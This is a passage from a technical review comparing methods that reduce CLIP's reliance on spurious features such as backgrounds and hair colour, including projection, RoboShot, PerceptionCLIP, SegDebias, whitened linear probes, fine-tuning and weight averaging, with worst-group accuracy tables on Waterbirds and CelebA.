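In the last row, the phrase about water is also close to waterbirds, which is plausible for text from the web. Removing it corrects the classification of the landbird on water but also removes evidence about the bird, so the classifier gets the easy image wrong.

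Chuang and colleagues measured cosine similarities to test whether CLIP's text vectors contain the spurious feature. The vector for waterbirds was more similar to the water phrase than to the land phrase (0.70 versus 0.65), and the vector for landbirds was more similar to the land phrase (0.75 versus 0.66). On CelebA, blond hair was closer to "female" (0.85 versus 0.77) and dark hair to "male" (0.83 versus 0.78). These gaps are about the same size on both datasets, although zero-shot CLIP does far worse on Waterbirds. The text vectors therefore cannot fully explain its performance, which must also depend on how strongly the image embeddings represent the spurious feature and how well the class names match what the images show.

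Since a few phrases may capture a background poorly, Chuang and colleagues also calibrate the projection. They write pairs of phrases that share a class and differ only in the spurious feature, like "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After the projection, the embeddings z_i and z_j of such a pair should be nearly the same. Penalising the remaining difference over a set S of pairs gives

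P* = P ( I + (λ/|S|) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ )⁻¹,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between the embeddings is 0.2. With λ = 1,000, the value they used, the inverse shrinks that direction by a factor of 201. No images or labels enter the calculation. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

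| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | Projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% (77.3%) | 48.1% (83.6%) | 74.0% (78.7%) |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% (84.4%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 68.8% (84.5%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% (82.3%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

Calibration raises worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by 3 to 34 points. The plain projection is less reliable. It appears to fail for ResNet-50 on CelebA, but those figures are identical to the ones for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, so they may be a copying error.

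### Finding out what to remove

Chuang and colleagues' method requires someone to know in advance which features are spurious, such as background or gender. Adila and colleagues' system, RoboShot, uses a language model to identify them. It prompts the model for spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds and gets answers such as "water background" and "land background". RoboShot subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to get a direction, then removes that direction from the image embeddings. It also prompts the model for true differences, such as beak length, and strengthens those directions.

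| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% → 54.4% | 80.7% → 82.0% | 72.7% → 80.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% → 45.2% | 88.7% → 79.9% | 74.3% → 82.6% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% → 54.8% | 90.1% → 78.5% | 79.7% → 77.2% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% → 41.0% | 72.0% → 50.9% | 77.2% → 83.4% |

ALIGN's average accuracy on Waterbirds falls almost to chance level, which is 50% for two classes. This could happen if the phrase also captures the birds, as in the last row of the worked example. AltCLIP and the larger CLIP model improve on the worst group, but their average accuracy drops by about 10 points.

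For ViT-B/32, most of the gain comes from removing the harmful directions, which on its own raises worst-group accuracy to 50.4%. Strengthening the helpful directions alone reaches only 30.2%. The result also depends heavily on the language model, since the 54.4% comes from ChatGPT's answers and three weaker models gave between 32.4% and 39.9%. RoboShot doesn't need a person to name the spurious feature, but it does need the language model's answers to identify it correctly.

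PerceptionCLIP, the method that An and colleagues proposed, works differently because it leaves the background in. It first estimates how probable each background z is for an image x, then classifies the bird separately for each background, and combines the results:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

If the background is land, the model scores the image against "a photo of a landbird, on land" and "a photo of a waterbird, on land". Both descriptions mention land, so the land in the image should raise both scores by about the same amount.

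When An and colleagues used only "on land" and "on water" as backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.3% to 66.1% for ViT-B/32, fell from 26.8% to 16.1% for ViT-B/16, and hardly changed for the other two models. Adding more specific backgrounds, such as a forest, raised worst-group accuracy by 13 to 20 points for all four models, though ViT-B/32's average accuracy fell by almost 9 points. On CelebA, naming gender helped three of the four models by 1 to 7 points.

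An and colleagues say their method is sensitive to the wording of the descriptions. Adila and colleagues showed how sensitive such methods can be. They wrote a separate description for each combination of bird and background and chose the best match for each image, without estimating the background first. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.9% to 43.5% for ViT-B/32, but fell from 27.3% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN.

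*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) needs the name of the object, but not of the spurious feature. One model locates the object, such as the bird or, in CelebA, the hair, and another outlines it. The method then slightly alters the rest of the image until that part is equally similar to all the class descriptions, puts the original object back, and gives the resulting image to CLIP.

With ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. The smaller models gained about 10 points on Waterbirds but lost 5 to 8 points on average. When everything but the bird was removed from the image, ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy was only 56.5%, so much of the remaining error cannot come from the background. Cut-out birds may be too unlike CLIP's training images, or CLIP may not associate them with the word "waterbird". The method also can't help when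 the spurious feature lies within the object's outline, such as a bird's colour.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these repairs, which changes CLIP's image encoder itself. The encoder's attention heads move information between regions of an image. The method uses a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, to split the matrix that determines what a head passes on into separate directions. It then describes each direction with the words whose text embeddings best reconstruct it. One direction, for instance, matches "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A language model picks out the directions related to backgrounds, and the method sets their singular values to zero.

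For OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, removing the selected directions raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6% and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%, so the gain depends on which directions are removed. An older method that removes whole heads reached 68.0% worst-group accuracy, so removing selected directions instead adds less than 3 points.

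The table compares the five methods on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. The studies use different model versions, class descriptions and, apparently, test images, so their gains are more comparable than their final scores. Only two studies, Chuang et al. and Wu and Cai, report the same starting point.

| Method | What has to be known | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, calibrated | The spurious feature | 45.3% → 68.8% | 84.4% → 84.5% |
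| Adila and colleagues | The classes; a language model names the feature | 27.3% → 45.2% | 88.7% → 79.9% |
| An and colleagues, more backgrounds | The spurious feature and its possible values | 44.6% → 61.1% | 90.6% → 87.7% |
| Wu and Cai | The object to look at | 45.3% → 71.6% | 84.4% → 88.2% |
| Gentile and colleagues | The kind of feature, such as backgrounds | 47.9% → 70.6% | 73.5% → 82.7% |

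Researchers developed all five methods already knowing that the background is the spurious feature in Waterbirds. Even a method that does not need this information may have benefited from it, because its designers could see which versions worked.

### Why prompts matter less under natural shifts

These gains seem to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that the wording of class descriptions does not explain CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. An and colleagues' ImageNet results help reconcile the two. For ViT-B/16, the table compares a single description per class, OpenAI's 80 phrasings, and PerceptionCLIP with four attributes (such as the artistic medium or the object's condition).

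| Test set | One description | 80 phrasings | Four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2% | 48.3% | 49.1% |

Better descriptions slightly improve accuracy on both the shifted sets and ordinary ImageNet images. From the first column to the last, average accuracy on the four shifted sets rises by 3.1 points and ImageNet accuracy by 2.0. Any gain in effective robustness is therefore small, whereas worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds can change by 20 or 30 points.

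The tests probably explain the difference. Waterbirds has two classes and one known spurious feature, so removing a single direction can change most of the wrong answers. Many features change at once between photographs and sketches, and no phrase covers them all. With 1,000 classes, the background also pushes the model towards a different wrong answer in each image. Fang and colleagues varied the wording of descriptions but did not remove any directions, so removing one might still help under a natural shift with one dominant spurious feature.

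### Linear probes

OpenAI's paper on CLIP gave the best-known evidence that fitting a linear probe can reduce robustness. Radford and colleagues fitted one to the embeddings of their best model, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven natural distribution shifts fell slightly. The probe gained 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but lost accuracy on the other four ImageNet variants: 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

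Effective robustness fell much more than these accuracies did, because a model with 85.4% on ImageNet should do far better on shifted images than one with 76.2%. The probe helped on the one shifted set whose images were collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's. This suggests it learned regularities in how those images were collected, and Radford and colleagues raised the possibility that it was exploiting spurious correlations. The encoder was frozen, so the drop in robustness came entirely from the classifier. Zhang and Ré's probes on Waterbirds and CelebA likewise lowered worst-group accuracy in three of four cases.

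A probe can also favour a spurious feature for a reason unrelated to how well it predicts the label. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of fitting probes favours directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. Fitting a probe normally penalises large weights. If the embeddings vary widely between water and land but only slightly between bird shapes, a small weight on the background has the same effect as a large weight on the shape and incurs a smaller penalty.

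To make this precise, they rescale the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1. In these coordinates, ordinary fitting minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i v·z_i) + τ Σ_k v_k²/λ_k,

where z_i is the rescaled embedding of image i, v contains the weights, ℓ is the classification loss, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ_k is the original variance in direction k. If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the shape direction a variance of 1, relying on the background costs 25 times less. Whitening means fitting the probe to the rescaled embeddings in the first place, so the penalty becomes τ Σ v_k² and no longer depends on the original variances.

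On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over an otherwise identical probe. It also helped on CelebA, but made no statistically significant difference on MultiNLI, a text benchmark whose spurious feature is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and it may also be needed to classify some examples correctly. The method requires neither group labels nor knowledge of the spurious feature.

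Whitening does not make the background less predictive, and it would not change the predictions of the least-squares probe in the earlier calculation, because that probe has no penalty on its weights. The theorem in Holstege and colleagues' paper covers an artificial setting in which the core and spurious features are equally noisy, apart from their scale. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and both features have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their class values, as in the paper's simulation, the whitened classifier gives the spurious feature about 2% of the weight of the core feature, after allowing for scale. If the standard deviation is 1, this rises to 59%. Whitening therefore helps most when the encoder already represents the core feature with little noise.

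The main image experiments used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet labels and fine-tuned on each benchmark, so the gain doesn't depend on captions. An encoder trained with captions could benefit too, but how much would depend on which of its features vary most.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains the encoder further on labelled images, usually together with a new classifier. The spurious correlation in those images can therefore change the embedding as well as the classifier's weights.

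Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) describe another cause in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A new classifier usually starts with random weights, so the encoder first adjusts to a classifier that is still poor. These adjustments change the embedding mostly along directions that occur in the training images, while features that appear only in unusual images stay roughly the same. The classifier adapts to the changed features and no longer treats the two kinds of features consistently. Over ten datasets, fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on ordinary test images and 7 points less accurate on shifted ones. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from it avoids much of the damage.

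Fine-tuning may change a model fairly little. When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets and birds, the directions in its attention heads hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features. They did not measure robustness in this experiment, but the result is consistent with methods that recover robustness without further training.

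Weight averaging is the simplest of these. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues start from the zero-shot model's weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned model's weights θ₁ and use

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for some α between 0 and 1. On five natural shifts of ImageNet, this was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. Averaging the weights of two networks normally gives a useless model, but it works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and doesn't move far away.

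Zhang and Ré tested a version for frozen encoders that mixes a linear probe's outputs with those of the zero-shot classifier. For linear classifiers, this is the same as averaging the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | 49.8% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 25.7% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
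| ResNet-50, CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | 85.6% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.1% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The mixture outperforms both the probe and the zero-shot classifier in three cases and ties with the probe in the fourth. On CelebA, adding a probe with only 11.9% worst-group accuracy still improves a zero-shot classifier with 74.0%. The two classifiers must make different mistakes, and the probe presumably fits the benchmark's labels for blond hair more closely.

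Another option is to fine-tune with the loss from pre-training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns each label into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and trains both encoders to match images with these phrases. The text encoder still supplies the classifier's weights, so training doesn't start from a random classifier. Averaged over seven shifted test sets, this method was 4.2 points more accurate than standard fine-tuning and over a point more accurate than the method of Kumar and colleagues.

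This gain can't come from caption richness, since the phrases contain only the class name. It more likely comes from keeping the embedding close to its pre-trained state, as weight averaging and starting from a probe also do. All three methods preserve robustness that the model already has. If the pre-trained model relies on backgrounds, as zero-shot CLIP does on Waterbirds, preserving its behaviour does not fix that reliance.

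### Fine-tuning against a spurious feature

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) use language both to find a spurious feature and to train against it. To find candidates, an object detector lists what else appears in the images of a class. For each such feature s, they compute

δ(s) = accuracy on images with s − accuracy on images without s.

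CLIP's ResNet-50 recognises a baby's pacifier less reliably when no baby is in the picture, and it labelled one such pacifier a bottle. A large δ does not prove that a feature is spurious, because a model may also do worse on taxis that are not yellow, even though yellow is a reasonable sign of a taxi. Someone who knows the task therefore has to judge each candidate feature.

They then fine-tune only the final projections into the shared space, adding terms to CLIP's loss that pull together embeddings from the same class and push apart those from different classes. A spurious-feature term does the same for groups, so embeddings of waterbirds on water move away from those of waterbirds on land as well as from those of landbirds. The image version of this term needs a background label for each image, while the text version uses only phrases that mention the class and the background.

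This method trains the model to distinguish backgrounds so that it relies on them less. It represents the background separately in the embedding, so the difference between the two classes no longer has to include it, whereas a projection removes a direction altogether. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy 23% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 32% higher for its ViT, with the same average accuracy. They also found that CLIP had not learned CelebA's link between gender and hair colour, which is consistent with its comparatively good zero-shot results on that dataset.

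You et al. try to avoid needing any description of the spurious feature. They first confirm that retraining only CLIP's last layer on group-balanced data greatly improves worst-group accuracy. This retraining requires group labels, so their own method uses the model's mistakes instead. It collects training images that CLIP misclassifies, many of which should come from the conflict groups, and moves each image's embedding towards the centre of its own class and away from that of the other class.

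You et al. report large improvements over ordinary training, which had left both their models below 60% accuracy on the worst group of each benchmark. The approach depends on misclassified images coming mostly from the conflict groups. If CLIP misclassifies an image because the label is wrong or the bird is hidden, moving that image's representation towards its class centre does not reduce the model's reliance on backgrounds.

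### Which repairs depend on captions

Several of these methods would work with any good encoder. Whitening uses only the embeddings, and Holstege and colleagues tested it on a network trained with labels. Two other methods, retraining the last layer on balanced groups and moving misclassified images towards their class centre, need labelled images but no text encoder. Cutting out the object also works for image-only encoders, although Wu and Cai use a text prompt to find the object.

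Projection, PerceptionCLIP and the text version of Yang and colleagues' loss depend on captions because they need a text encoder that shares an embedding space with the image encoder. Captions are mainly a convenience, though. One could estimate the same background direction for DINOv2 by averaging its embeddings of empty seascapes and subtracting the average for forests. This would require two sets of scenery photographs instead of the two phrases CLIP needs. Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 would also need labelled bird images to make a classifier.

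Weight averaging needs a robust classifier to average with, and CLIP's text encoder supplies one without further training. In Fang and colleagues' YFCC experiment, SimCLR followed by training on labels taken from captions was about as robust as CLIP, so a classifier trained that way might work equally well.

When labels are available, the best results on Waterbirds don't require captions. Group DRO with an ImageNet network reached a worst-group accuracy above 90%, as did a plain probe on the largest DINOv2 model. Methods that repair CLIP without labelled birds raised its worst-group accuracy to between 70% and 75% at best. These methods are most useful when a task has no labelled images but someone can specify what the classifier should ignore or which part of the image it should use.
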